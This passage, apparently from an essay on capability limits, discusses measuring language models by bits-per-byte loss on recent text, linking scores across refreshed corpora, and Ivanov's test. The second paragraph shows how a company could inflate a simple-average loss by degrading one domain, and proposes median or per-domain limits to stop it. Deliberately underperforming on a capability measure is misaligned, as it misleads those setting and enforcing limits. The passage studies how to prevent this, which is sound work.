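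Text that a company has seen would have to be replaced, and scores from before and after each replacement aren't directly comparable. Scoring an old model on both versions can link them. Suppose the old model scores 0.60 bits per byte on the 2026 text and 0.63 on the 2027 text, while a new model scores 0.57 on the 2027 text. The new model leads by 0.06, which corresponds to 0.54 on the 2026 scale. This would exaggerate its progress if the old model did worse on the 2027 text partly because its training data predated the latest names and software. If that accounts for 0.02 of its loss, the real lead is 0.04. Keeping a fixed set of older text alongside the new would give a second estimate.

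Using many domains discourages a company from raising its loss on purpose, because it would have to weaken its model at nearly everything. But this works only if the limit isn't based on a simple average. With ten equally weighted domains, a company could raise its average loss by 0.04 by raising the loss on just one domain by 0.4. A limit on the median domain, or a separate limit for each, would prevent this. Separate scores would also help with Ord's objection, since anyone could see whether code had improved more than everything else.

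Ivanov's test already has several of these features. The text is recent and covers several kinds of writing, and he adjusts the losses for tokenizer differences. He published his program but withheld the text for copyright reasons. Other researchers can run his collection scripts, but they may get different text, and those who want identical data have to ask him for it. Anyone making a shared corpus from recent web pages would need permission to distribute them, or a single organization to hold the official copy.
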